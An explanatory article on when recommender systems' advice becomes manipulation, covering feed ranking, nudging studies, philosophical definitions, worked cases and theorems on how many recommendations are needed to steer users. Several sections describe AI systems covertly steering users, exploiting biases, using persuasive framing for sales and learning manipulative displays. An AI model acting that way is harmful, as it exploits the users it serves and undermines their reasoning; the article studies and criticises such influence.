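# Manipulation by recommender systems that advise users on choices

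## How a recommender gives advice and how users respond

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that suggests options to a person, such as a film on a streaming service, a product in an online shop or a route in a navigation app. The idea dates from 1979, when Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that sorted readers into "stereotypes" by their answers to questions and suggested books to match. Most later systems infer tastes from behaviour instead. Collaborative filtering picks items that people with similar histories liked, while content-based filtering picks items that resemble what the same user liked before. Some of the newest systems run on language models and give advice in free text, so they can present arguments for an option as well as list it.

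A recommender that gives advice leaves the final choice to the user. A driver can ignore the suggested route, and a shopper can scroll past the suggested kettle. Yet the advice can change what people do, and the system's designer can select it with that effect in mind. Writers on the subject disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, but they have the same basic arrangement in mind. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe it as a chain in which an algorithm turns data into a recommendation and a human turns the recommendation into a decision. The human's part can greatly affect the result. Xu and Dean cite a study in which clinicians with machine-learning recommendations chose antidepressants no more accurately than clinicians without them, and both groups did worse than the machine-learning system alone.

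### One recommendation from start to finish

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is convenient to study because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the feed back from the screen through roughly 615,000 lines of released code. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest found through models of the user's interests and past interactions. Data about the user therefore shape the result before any ranking begins.

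Next, machine-learning models predict how likely each candidate post is to draw a reply, like, repost, profile click, video view or negative feedback from this user. As *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) explains, the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. The weights reflect the company's objective. Bekavac and Mayer relay figures from the 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. On those two terms alone, a post with a 2% chance of drawing a reply (0.02 × 27 = 0.54) outscored a post with a 50% chance of drawing a like (0.50). In the weights that X published in August 2026, the value of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. A company can thus change what its recommender optimizes for by editing a number.

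Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. A last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. The user then scrolls, replies to one post and skips twenty, and those reactions become data for the next round. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes this loop formally. The recommender in its model consists of a policy that picks items and a learning algorithm that uses the user's past responses to improve the policy. The system therefore collects responses only to the items it chose to show, and gets no direct evidence of how the user would have responded to the others.

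Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the published code. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders often cannot reconstruct why a particular post came first, even though they can name the stages of the feed.

### Whose objective the advice serves

*Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) says the definition of a recommender as a system that finds good items is too broad to be useful. A designer also has to specify the space of options, what counts as a good recommendation, and how to measure performance. An online shop may count a recommendation as good if it ends in a purchase, and a news site may count clicks. A hotel booking service that aims to support decisions has to account for the traveller's goals, which are harder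 to measure.

None of these measures is the same as the user's interest, and even accurate predictions can conflict with it. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, give the example of a recipe recommender that has learned that a user likes unhealthy food. Suggesting more of it accurately predicts what the user will pick but may be poor advice. Commercial aims widen the gap. Jesse and Jannach note that some providers build profit-aware systems, which balance a suggestion's value to the customer against its value to the firm. The two often coincide, because a shop that gives bad advice loses trust, but they need not.

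A recommender can also give advice meant to benefit the public. If every driver takes the fastest route, that route can become congested, so a planner who wants the least total delay would send some drivers another way. Google tested a mild version of this in a six-month experiment in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). On alternate days, Google Maps steered trips away from about 100 congested road segments per city and towards routes with similar travel times. Fewer than 2% of observed trips received altered advice. Median speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all the segments affected. Although traffic improved overall, some diverted drivers may have had slower trips, but any delay was probably small because the alternatives took about as long as the original routes.

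Sometimes the user can choose the objective. Google's help page for Maps describes a setting that makes the app consider fuel use as well as speed and recommend the most fuel-efficient route when it takes about as long as the fastest one. Drivers who want only the fastest route can turn the setting off. Most feeds and shops don't give users comparable control over how much each objective counts.

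### More recommendations than actions

The action set contains the *k* actions the user can take, and the recommendation space contains the *m* recommendations the system can give. A driver with three routes to work has *k* = 3. If the app can recommend any one of these routes and nothing else, *m* is also 3.

Real apps can do more. Suppose this one can highlight any of the three routes, list them in any of six orders, and attach one of four reasons to the highlighted route: fastest, least fuel, fewest turns, or most popular. That makes 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 recommendations for three routes. There can also be fewer recommendations than routes. A roadside sign that either reads "delays ahead" or stays blank has *m* = 2, however many routes there are.

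A recommendation need not name an action. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, simulate drivers with three routes and recommendation spaces of between 3 and 93 signals. They compare the signals to colours, which mean nothing until a driver has some experience of what tends to happen after each one. Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendation with Generative Models*, describe recommenders that can write an explanation, assemble a bundle of products or create a new item to order. A system that composes its own sentences has too many possible recommendations to list. How far a larger *m* extends what a recommender can lead people to do depends on how those people respond. Distinctions that users never notice add nothing, so if the driver ignores the order of the list, the 72 recommendations above work like 12.

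### Four channels of advice

The route example varied several things at once. Selection is which options the user sees, and ranking is the order they appear in. Wording is how the system describes an option, and explanation is the reason it gives for suggesting that option to this user. Jesse and Jannach treat selection and ranking as nudges, meaning features of a choice environment that guide people without forcing them. Showing only part of a catalogue is a "hiding" nudge, and placing an item at the top is a "positioning" nudge. Their survey of the literature collected 87 nudging mechanisms, about half of which change the information people see without changing the options. They also note, citing earlier work, that no presentation is entirely neutral, because some option has to come first.

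Selecting which options to show can come close to removing the others. A film that never appears on the home screen remains in the catalogue, but only someone who already knows of it will look for it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix randomly divided users among eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of some titles from outside it. Because the groups were assigned at random, researchers can attribute differences in viewing between them to what the service displayed.

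Studies can also isolate the effect of how a recommendation is worded and explained. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran two randomised studies with 529 participants in total, one on instant coffee and one on hotels. Every participant received options that matched their stated preferences, and a language model wrote the explanation beside each option. Explanations that only disclosed sustainability information had almost no effect on choices. Participants chose a sustainable option 69% of the time when the model framed the same information persuasively, and 67% of the time when it appealed to what other people do. Plain disclosure did improve participants' opinion of the explanations, so users' ratings of advice are a poor guide to how much it influences their choices.

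That result also shows why it is only partly reassuring that a system explains its recommendations. Halimeh and colleagues list seven goals an explanation can serve, taken from an established framework: transparency, persuasiveness, trust, scrutability (letting users correct their profile), effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. An explanation can get people to consider an item (persuasiveness) without helping them choose well (effectiveness).

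### Three kinds of user

A user's response rule specifies what the user does after each possible recommendation. In the simplest models, the rule is fixed. Xu and Dean write it as *y* = *g*(*n*, *x′*), where *n* is the recommendation, *x′* is the features of the case that the person notices, and *y* is the decision. Their example is a loan manager who habitually underrates high chances of repayment. The algorithm estimates a 0.8 chance that an applicant will repay. If it reports 0.8, the manager acts as though the chance were 0.67. If it falsely reports 0.94, the manager acts as though the chance were 0.8, which matches the algorithm's estimate. Because the rule is fixed, the manager never catches on to the false reports.

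A fixed rule for how users respond can include chance. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (Bang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses past trips to estimate the probability that a driver will follow a given suggestion. The records show only whether the driver complied, so the model divides the remaining probability equally among the other routes. With three routes and a 70% chance of compliance, each of the other two gets 15%. The recommender can then account for expected noncompliance when choosing what to suggest. Bang and colleagues tested this approach in simulated traffic.

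The second kind of user learns from results. Carissimo and colleagues represent such users as Q-learners, simple learning agents that keep a table of how well each action has paid after each signal. The rows are recommendations and the columns are routes. Each entry is an estimated reward, here the travel time with a minus sign, so that numbers nearer zero are better. One of the starting tables in their simulations looks like this, with the routes relabelled:

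| Recommendation | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take A" | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |
| "Take B" | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| "Take C" | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The recommender picks the row and the driver picks the column, usually the one with the best entry in that row. After the trip the driver revises the single entry just used:

*q* ← *q* + α(*r* − *q*)

*q* is the old entry, *r* is the reward from the trip, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves towards *r*. The general form of Q-learning also counts expected future rewards, but Carissimo and colleagues give these zero weight in their main experiments and set α to 0.1. Suppose the app shows "Take A". The best entry in the first row is −1.5, so the driver takes A, meets traffic and arrives after 1.9 units of time. The reward is −1.9, and the entry becomes −1.5 + 0.1 × (−1.9 + 1.5) = −1.54. The other eight entries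 don't change, and A remains the driver's response to "Take A".

Q-learners also try a random action now and then. Suppose the driver hears "Take A" again but tries C and arrives in 1.2. The entry for C in the "Take A" row rises from −2 to −1.92. After nine such trips it would be about −1.51, just better than the −1.54 for A. From then on the driver responds to "Take A" by taking C, but still responds to "Take B" by taking B. The advice serves only as a label for a row in the table, so the named route gets no extra weight and colours would work just as well as route names.

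In most of these simulations the recommender knows every driver's table exactly. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that no real system could and do not regard the model as directly applicable to humans. The model shows, in a form simple enough to calculate, how advice can change later behaviour through the experiences it leads to.

The third kind of user reasons about the adviser's aims. When a hotel site marks one room as "recommended", a user with a fixed habit books it, and a learner recalls how earlier recommended rooms turned out. The reasoning user wonders whether the site earns a higher commission on that room, and trusts the label less. Xu and Dean also analyse this kind of decision maker, who knows that the recommendations are meant to steer them and responds strategically. Once aware that the numbers were inflated, the loan manager from their earlier example would start to adjust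 them downward.

People also consider how their behaviour will affect what the system recommends later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved differently depending on what they were told about how a recommendation algorithm worked and whether it would personalise their later suggestions. Some said they acted to help the algorithm, and others said they were hiding information from it. Such behaviour alters the feedback the system uses, since a click meant to shape later recommendations may reveal little about what the user likes.

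## When influence on a choice becomes manipulation

A recommendation influences a choice when the user chooses something they would not have chosen under a stated baseline. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about when such influence amounts to manipulation. They can also disagree about whether a recommendation influenced the choice at all, because the same recommendation can have a large effect against one baseline and none against another.

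### The choice of baseline

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models a recommendation as a bonus added to a title's true value to the user, who then picks whatever scores highest. If the user's favourite beats another title by less than the bonus, recommending the other title overturns the user's own ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a film is worth 10 to a user, a series is worth 8, going to bed is worth 10.5, and the bonus is 3. With no recommendation, the user goes to bed. Recommending the film raises its score to 13, and recommending the series raises its score to 11, so the user watches whichever one the service recommends.

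Suppose the service recommends the series. Compared with no recommendation, this has kept the user up. Compared with a random choice between the two titles, it has only raised the chance that the user watches the series from 50% to 100%, since the user would have watched something either way. Compared with recommending the film, which would have been more accurate, it has moved the user from a favourite to a second choice. If the accurate recommendation is the baseline, recommending the film counts as no influence, although it too would have kept the user up.

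Even a baseline of "no recommendation" has to be defined. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask whether it means a random feed, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. They also warn against using a person's initial state as the baseline. People change without anyone manipulating them, and a news recommender that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs for the better.

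Experiments on influence need a baseline for comparison. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list and found substantial but uneven gains for consumers. A bestseller list also directs people towards whatever is already popular, so the experiment didn't measure how shoppers would fare with no list. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared people who talked to a language model with people who read static information cards that also favoured one side. Their studies, with 10,101 participants, therefore measured the effect of conversation beyond that of slanted reading, which may be less than the whole effect of slanted advice.

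The accurate recommendation seems to be the fairest standard, but applying it requires someone to know what is accurate. Khosrowi and Beck question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter to people's welfare.

The choice of baseline changes the measured size of an effect as well as its direction. Mondragón Briseño (2024), in *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, simulated readers using a book recommender. Their preferences changed by 9.79% when the system secretly favoured certain books, by 4.01% when readers knew about the favouritism, and by 2.58% when there was none. The effect of secret favouritism was therefore 9.79% measured against the readers' starting preferences, but 7.21 percentage points against an ordinary recommender. Secrecy alone, the decisive feature in the best-known account of manipulation, added 5.78 points. This figure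 depends on how the simulation represents readers' awareness.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. The weaknesses include common mental shortcuts, such as following the crowd, and personal circumstances, such as debt or insecurity.

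Defining manipulation as covert influence separates it from two open kinds of influence: persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion, which leaves only one reasonable option. Deception counts as manipulation because planting a false belief influences someone covertly. A nutrition label is not manipulative, since it helps people think, but putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experts drawing a similar line between influence without a person's full awareness or understanding and honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs.

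*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence was generated as candidates for what must be hidden when influence is covert. Most shoppers know that a shop wants to sell them something, but few know why one kettle came first, and some won't realise that software wrote its description. If hiding any one of the three is enough, nearly every recommender influences people covertly, but very few do if only a hidden outcome counts.

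Klenk also denies that manipulation has to be hidden. *(Online) Manipulation* gives the example of Zaire, a marketing specialist who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She recognises the targeting and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision anyway. In Klenk's second objection, a car salesperson plays on a buyer's pride. On the hidden-influence view, this is not manipulation if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesperson does exactly the same thing either way. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to the target, and that policymakers would then educate users when they should be restraining sellers.

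Susser and colleagues have a partial reply. They treat open guilt-tripping or temptation as an attempt at manipulation that failed, because people who know about an influence can take it into account. Zaire's case directly challenges that assumption. So part of the dispute is about an empirical question, namely how far knowing about an influence lets people discount it. The answer may well differ between a sponsored kettle and an advertisement that touches on a fear.

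### Indifference to the user's reasons

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because a manipulator may plan with great care.

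The later version also replaces the manipulator's intention with the function of the influence. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" system, whose function is to keep people watching. It doesn't select videos based on whether they give the viewer a good reason to watch, so Klenk classes such systems as manipulative regardless of what their designers intended.

The definition leaves open whether manipulation is wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without revealing the reasons, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. On Klenk's view, even sound arguments can be manipulative. Klenk borrows the example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they happen to win votes, and who would lie if lies worked better.

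The drawback of this account is that any ranker that selects purely for clicks counts as manipulative, even one whose suggestions users would be grateful for. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative, and suggests comparing the method a system used with the one it would have used if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A designer could apply this test to written explanations by checking whether the system would still choose the same wording if it were rewarded only for helping users judge an option, not for selling it.

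### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that existing definitions of manipulation combine in different ways, and explain why each is hard to measure. They do not propose a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the user's behaviour. A ranker rewarded for purchases has such a path, from recommendation to purchase to reward. A system with this incentive may not act on it, because it may have too little data or training to learn how. Systems that maximise reward over a longer period have more opportunity to influence users, since a long series of recommendations might make someone addicted to a feed even though no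 single recommendation can.

Covertness is a matter of degree here. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This distinction fits Zaire's case badly, because she doesn't accept the advertising but nobody has taken away her options.

Judging whether a recommender harms someone again requires a baseline, at least on one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, where an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. The judgment also depends on values, for example when deciding whether a change in political views counts as harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always harms the process of deciding, because it bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, and it may also lead to a bad outcome. In their experiments, how often a model used manipulative cues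 did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting such cues in a recommender's messages is therefore a poor way to estimate its effect.

### What intent means for a trained system

The hidden-influence account requires intention, but it is not obvious how to identify intention in a trained recommender. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They report several more precise definitions. Under Ashton's basic definition, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

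A recommender system may intend one result of its display but not another. Consider a hotel ranker that can choose which rooms to rank first, estimates how likely each display is to produce a booking, registers bookings, and receives a reward for each one. It arguably intends the booking. But it may have no separate estimate of a traveller's anxiety, so it does not necessarily intend to exploit that anxiety, even if its most successful display does so.

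Another approach, from Kenton and colleagues, is to test whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose the ranker has learned to put "only one left" beside rooms. Engineers could retrain it on simulated travellers who leave when they see that message. If the ranker drops the message and finds another that produces bookings, it was using the first one because of its effect on people. This test helps to rule out accidents, such as a harmful display that appears once while a system is trying options at random. However, outsiders rarely have the access needed to run such tests, and the way the system represents its users may be hard to identify from its internal numbers.

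*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) defines manipulation without requiring intention. In its example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to find interesting videos. Without the engineer intending it, the algorithm learns to show extremist propaganda, because even people who hate it keep watching. The essay proposes that a behaviour can be manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational choice and if that tendency helps to explain why the behaviour occurs. The second condition excludes a stranger who awakens a recovering drinker's craving by happening to look like the drinker's former partner, since the effect on the drinker doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

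In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) agrees that intention should not decide whether influence is manipulative. A company may have no specific intention, its employees may not have foreseen the outcome, and attributing intentions to an algorithm is controversial. But Graff doubts that anyone can usually explain why a large neural network produced a particular output, which makes the essay's second condition hard to apply. Graff would instead ask whether the influence predictably puts a person's autonomy at risk and whether the company could have refrained. This resembles a test for negligence, and it leaves open whether to call the result manipulation.

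### Why ordinary recommendations may be acceptable

A more favourable view comes from European private law, which is concerned with people's freedom to make their own contracts. Since some option always has to come first, using software to choose it is not in itself manipulative. Shoppers know that a commercial site exists to sell. A suggestion is an offer, and most people can easily decline an offer of ordinary goods. Seeing similar products may help them decide. A truthful "bestseller" label appeals to the habit of following the crowd, but it also gives shoppers some information, since other buyers may have had good reasons for their choice.

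A ranking becomes manipulative if it uses a hidden criterion that users would not expect, such as payment for a high position. People take a high rank as a sign of quality or relevance, so the ranking gives them a false belief. Disclosing the criterion usually removes the problem.

Timing and targeting can also make a recommendation manipulative. A site might detect stress in real time and use the moment to sell a meditation app, or show a loan offer to someone in financial trouble who is reading the news. Disclosure helps less here, because "We recommend this because you are stressed" doesn't tell the person that the company expects stress to make them accept a worse price.

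The argument is strongest where declining is easy and users understand the seller's motive. Its claim that recommendations are easy to resist is weaker. Users can decline an offer with one click, but they may not notice how ranking or wording has shaped their preference. In the coffee and hotel studies described earlier, rewording the same sustainability information changed what many participants chose.

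### Four cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on the same examples. In the first, a shop ranks a kettle at the top because the manufacturer paid, and does not label it as an advertisement. This is objectionable on every account. The shop hides the payment, exploits customers' trust in the top position, and does not choose the ranking to show them reasons for buying the kettle. If the shop trains its ranker on revenue that includes such payments, incentive and intent are present along with covertness, though there may be no harm if the kettle is good. The ranking is objectionable even on the private-law view, because shoppers would not expect payment to decide it.

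A chatbot might truthfully tell a traveller that a hotel is quiet and near the station, both of which matter to the traveller. Susser and colleagues would call this persuasion. Klenk's view would depend on why the chatbot used the argument. If it selects whatever produces bookings, it is in the same position as the vote-seeking politician. Akbulut and colleagues include transparent goals in their description of rational persuasion, so an undisclosed commission would count against the chatbot. The chatbot must also choose its facts fairly, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone can manipulate with true statements, for instance by mentioning recent plane crashes to keep a person off a flight.

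The accounts disagree more about a navigation app that suggests a detour to relieve traffic. If the app presents the detour like any other route, the case resembles the cafeteria, because the driver cannot see the detour's purpose and tends to accept the first suggestion. One line on the screen explaining the purpose would make the influence open. On Klenk's account, the fault is instead that the app does nothing to reveal a good reason drivers may have to help reduce congestion. Whether the detour harms the driver depends on the baseline. The trip is slightly longer than the fastest route at that moment, but the driver may be better off than in a city where the app diverts nobody. Choosing routes by a criterion drivers don't expect is suspect in private law, but the concern is small here because following a route doesn't commit the driver to a contract.

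### An accurate shortlist that leaves some buyers worse off

The last case comes from a mathematical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026). The model has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A platform sells A and C, and without AI, buyers compare only those two. An AI assistant can also find B elsewhere, and it shows each buyer the two products that are best for them. It has exact information about how much the buyer values quality, and it does not factor the platform's revenue into its ranking.

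A product of quality *q* and price *p* is truly worth θ*q* − *p* to a buyer, where θ is the value the buyer places on a unit of quality. But when buyers compare the two products, they give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, meaning the one that differs proportionally more between the products. If price stands out, they act as though a product were worth δθ*q* − *p*, where δ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight on quality. Their judgment of one product therefore depends on the other product on the screen.

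In a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong, θ is $10 and δ is 0.6, so the buyer acts as though a unit of quality were worth $6. The qualities of A, B and C are 10, 8 and 5.

| | Price of A | Other product shown | Apparent value of A | Apparent value of the other | Buyer picks | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | $50 | C at $22 | $10 | $8 | A | $50 |
| With the assistant | $46 | B at $32 | $14 | $16 | B | $48 |

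Price stands out in both pairs. Product A costs $28 more than C for 5 extra units of quality, or $5.60 a unit, which is less than the $6 the buyer seems willing to pay. It costs $14 more than B for 2 extra units, or $7 a unit, which is above that limit. The buyer therefore switches to B, saving $18 compared with the earlier purchase but losing quality worth $20. Product A was still on the list and still the best choice, and it had become cheaper. The buyer would have gained $54 by buying it.

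Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", and it affects only some buyers. On a platform that sells A and C, total consumer surplus (the combined gain to all buyers) rises in every equilibrium they find with the assistant, because competition lowers prices and some people move up from C to B. The platform's profit falls, so it has no financial reason to favor this outcome. Letting an AI agent choose the product would remove the misleading comparison, but sellers would then set different prices, and some buyers could still lose.

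On most of the accounts, this is not manipulation. The assistant does not deliberately exploit a weakness or aim for a particular purchase, so its behavior does not meet the first part of Klenk's definition. Covertness and harm are present, since buyers don't notice the effect of the comparison and some end up worse off because of it, but incentive and intent are absent. On the private-law view, a recommender should show people good alternatives.

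### Where the accounts part

| Case | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Four features | Private-law view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid product first, no label | Manipulation | Manipulation | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm varies | Manipulation |
| Honest, persuasive argument | No | Only if chosen purely because it works | Incentive and intent if rewarded for sales; little covertness or harm | No |
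| Detour with its purpose unstated | Plausibly | Manipulation | Incentive, intent and covertness; little harm | Suspect, but little at stake |
| Accurate shortlist, some buyers lose | No | No | Covertness and harm only | No |

People who judge a message by its content and openness disagree about the honest argument with those who judge it by why the system chose it. Whether the detour is manipulation depends on how much a driver must know before the influence counts as open. The shortlist causes a loss that no test of intention detects, though Graff's approach might cover it once a company knows that its comparisons mislead some buyers and could prevent this.

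The shortlist would count as manipulation under the hidden-influence and indifference accounts if the platform had trained the assistant to choose the second product for profit, and the assistant had learned which comparisons push buyers towards high-commission goods. Some buyers might still see the same two products at the same prices and make the same mistake. Because their screens would look the same, an auditor would need to know what the platform trained the assistant to do.

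## How the number of possible recommendations affects what users can be led to do

A recommender that leaves the choice to the user can bring about an action only if at least one of its possible recommendations would lead the user to take it. The number of possible recommendations, *m*, therefore limits how many different actions it can bring about. The roadside sign with two settings, for example, can produce at most two different responses from a driver. Carissimo and colleagues built on this observation in two theorems about Q-learners. It is hard to say which real recommenders and users meet the theorems' assumptions.

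### The reachable set

The reachable set contains every action the recommender could induce at a given moment by choosing among its recommendations. For a Q-learner, an action belongs to the set if it has the highest entry in at least one row of the table. This definition ignores the learner's occasional random choices. Steering potential is the number of actions in the reachable set divided by *k*, the total number of actions.

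Suppose an app shows a driver one of three colours before each trip, and the driver's table holds these invented values, which are again negative travel times.

| Signal | Route A | Route B | Route C | Driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.0 | A |
| Blue | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.9 | A |
| Green | −1.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 | B |

The reachable set is A and B, so the steering potential is 2/3, and no colour will get this driver to take route C today. The reachable set may be different tomorrow, because each trip changes the table. If the driver sees green, takes B and meets a long enough jam, the entry for B could drop below −1.9, and then no colour would get the driver to take B either.

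For a group of users, Carissimo and colleagues count combinations of actions. The users' individual shares are multiplied together, so steering potential can become tiny. If an app can lead each of 100 drivers to either of two routes out of three, it can induce (2/3)^100 of all combinations, or about 2 in a billion billion. The app can still reach its target if the target is among those combinations. In the road network that Carissimo and colleagues study, for example, total delay is lowest when half the drivers take one route, half take another and nobody takes the third, so an app that aims to minimize delay doesn't need to be able to send anyone to the third route.

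The reachable set here measures the recommender's control over the user, but research on recommenders also uses "reachability" to describe the user's control over the recommender. In *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019), an item is reachable if a user could get the system to recommend it by changing their ratings.

### Adding a recommendation never shrinks the set

Carissimo and colleagues call their first theorem Increasing Reachability. To see why it holds, add a fourth colour, yellow, to the table above. The red, blue and green rows stay as they were, so red still leads to A and green still leads to B. The yellow row has a best action of its own. If that action is A or B, the reachable set stays the same, and if it is C, the set grows. In symbols, where *Q* is the old table and *Q′* is the table with the extra row:

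R(*Q′*) = R(*Q*) ∪ {best action in the new row}

A union can't be smaller than either of its parts, which completes the proof.

This argument holds for any user whose responses to the old recommendations stay the same when a new one becomes available. The user need not use Q-learning and may respond partly by chance. If the best of ten messages gives a 40% chance of a sale, the best of eleven gives at least 40%, because the seller can ignore the eleventh.

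But adding a new recommendation sometimes changes how users respond to the old ones. Suppose a shop marks some products "recommended" and then introduces a "highly recommended" label. Customers may now read the plain label as faint praise and stop following it. This can happen when users think about why the adviser chose one message over another, and the theorem does not apply to users whose responses change in this way.

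The theorem also compares two tables at a single moment. It doesn't imply that a driver who has spent a year with four colours is easier to steer than one who has spent a year with three, since the two would have had different experiences.

### When every action comes within reach

Increasing Reachability allows the set to stay the same size forever. To show that it eventually includes everything, Carissimo and colleagues add an assumption called Full Support, under which the values in each new row come from a distribution that gives every action some chance of being the best in the row. For a particular action, this chance is *p*.

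If each new row independently has probability *p* of favouring the action, the chance that none of the *m* rows favours it is (1 − *p*)^*m*. Since *p* is greater than 0, this shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, so the chance that at least one row favours the action approaches 1. The same holds for each of the *k* actions, so the reachable set comes to include them all, a result called the Global Reachability theorem.

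The table below gives the numbers. The middle columns are for three actions that are equally likely to be a row's favourite (*p* = 1/3 each). The last column is for a single unlikely action.

| *m* | Expected share of the three actions within reach | Chance that all three are within reach | Chance of reaching an action with *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 70% | 22% | 3% |
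| 10 | 98% | 95% | 10% |
| 93 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 61% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

For ordinary actions, the first ten possible recommendations provide nearly all the gain. Going from one to ten adds 65 percentage points to the expected share, and going from ten to 93 adds less than two. Unlikely actions need far more recommendations. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of reaching an action takes about 3/*p* recommendations, which is 300 when *p* is 0.01. If *p* is zero, (1 − *p*)^*m* equals 1 for every *m*, so adding recommendations has no effect. For example, a larger set of recommendations won't lead a driver to use toll roads if the driver would refuse whatever the app displayed.

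The numbers are large partly because the rows are random. With three recommendations, there is only a 22% chance that each favours a different route. A designer who could choose the rows would need exactly three recommendations. In the starting table shown earlier, each recommendation favours a different route, so the steering potential is already 100% at *m* = 3.

### The recommender has to know which one works

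A recommender may not know how to lead a user to an action, even when doing so is possible. Carissimo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the recommender can read every user's table.

With ten recommendations and a target action with *p* = 1/3, a recommender that can read the table has a 98% chance of success, because it needs only one of the ten rows to favour the target. A recommender that has no information about the table must pick a recommendation at random, so its chance is 1/3, and would still be 1/3 with 1,000 recommendations. In this model, a larger *m* helps only a recommender that can tell the rows apart.

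An app has to learn by trial how a driver responds to each signal. With 93 signals, trying each one once would take 93 trips, and the driver's table would keep changing during them. Companies can shorten this process by pooling data from similar users, which is how Carissimo and colleagues defend the assumption as a limiting case. Pooling helps only to the extent that those users respond alike. Even with perfect knowledge, some predictions will be wrong if users experiment. A driver who picks at random among three routes on 10% of trips will take the intended route 93% of the time.

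Evidence from political advertising suggests that it is hard to guess which message will work. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Popular theories, such as the idea that attacks, new facts or testimonials work best, explained very little of the difference between strong and weak advertisements. Features associated with larger effects in the 2018 races below presidential level were not associated with larger effects in the equivalent 2020 races. A campaign with ten advertisements therefore had to run experiments to learn which to use, and a recommender with ten wordings is probably in a similar position. But the recommender can test them much more cheaply, because it records what its users do next.

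### Whether new recommendations bring new responses

The step from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)^*m* is valid only if the rows are independent. Suppose the first row is drawn at random and every later row copies it. Each row, taken alone, still has a chance *p* of favouring the target, so Full Support seems to hold. But if the first row doesn't favour the target, none of the rows do, and the chance of failure stays at 1 − *p* however many rows the designer adds.

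Later recommendations can also be less likely to favour the target as a designer runs out of ideas. Suppose the first has a 1/4 chance of favouring it, the next 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. Although each chance is above zero, the chance that all of them fail is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below one half, so even an unlimited supply of such recommendations would leave the target out of reach half the time. Global Reachability excludes this case by drawing every recommendation's row from the same distribution, but a marketing team can't be sure that its recommendations meet this condition.

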